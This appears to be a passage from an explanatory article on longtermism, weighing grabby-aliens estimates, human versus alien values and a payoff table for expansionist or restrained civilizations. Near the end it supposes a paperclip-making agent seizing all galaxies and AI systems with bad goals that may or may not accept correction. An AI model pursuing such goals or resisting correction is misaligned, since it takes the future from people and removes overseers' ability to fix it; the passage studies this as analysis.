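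The 84% comes from Cook's version of the grabby aliens model, in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. This reasoning gives a lot of weight to one universe with about 150 grabby civilizations in each volume the size of the observable universe. There, a civilization from Earth would get roughly half the space it could have had without neighbors.

It is even less certain whether the others would use the space well. *Longtermist implications* quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who argue that we should prefer human settlers because what we would value after reflection probably depends on human culture and the human brain. It also quotes writers who consider humans unusually compassionate, and one who cites genocide and factory farming as counterevidence.

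Forethought's reasoning suggests that the difference between humans and aliens may matter less than it seems. If reflection doesn't lead people to the same values, then from any one person's point of view, most other humans would also waste nearly everything. If strong arguments, or something in the nature of experience, would lead all humans to the same values, they might lead aliens to those values too. The case for human settlers is strongest if reflection would lead humans, but not aliens, to the same values, which Forethought finds less plausible.

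### Good and bad, expansionist and restrained

Suppose a civilization can either take 100,000 galaxies or keep one and leave the rest. Each galaxy is worth 1 if its owner has good values and −1 if its owner has bad ones. If others come, they take 84% of what the civilization leaves. The table gives the total value of all 100,000 galaxies, with large numbers rounded.

| Civilization | Nobody else comes | Others with good values come | Others with bad values come |
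|---|---|---|---|
| Good values, expansionist | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Good values, restrained | 1 | 84,000 | −84,000 |
| Bad values, expansionist | −100,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Bad values, restrained | −1 | 84,000 | −84,000 |

Which column applies depends on facts about aliens and space travel, but what counts as good and whether the value of galaxies adds up are moral questions. In the table, the future is always better if a civilization with good values expands and if one with bad values stays at home, but the difference falls to 16,000 if the other civilizations share its values. If one galaxy were enough to come close to a ceiling on value, a good civilization would lose almost nothing by stopping there, as long as nobody with bad values took the rest.

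If an agent that makes worthless paperclips took all the galaxies, the value would be 0 in every column. That is 84,000 less than if good settlers had taken them, and 84,000 more than if bad ones had.

Civilizations and AI developers may not know whether their values are good. *Longtermist implications* suggests giving early AI systems an active aversion to colonizing space, which developers could remove later if the systems still accepted correction. If a system's goals were bad, the aversion would improve the outcome in all three columns. If its goals were good and nobody could remove the aversion, nearly all of the future's value could be lost.

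Humanity might leave the decision about whether to expand into space to wiser descendants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this possibility adds little to the value of surviving, because most of the harm they expect comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could make now.
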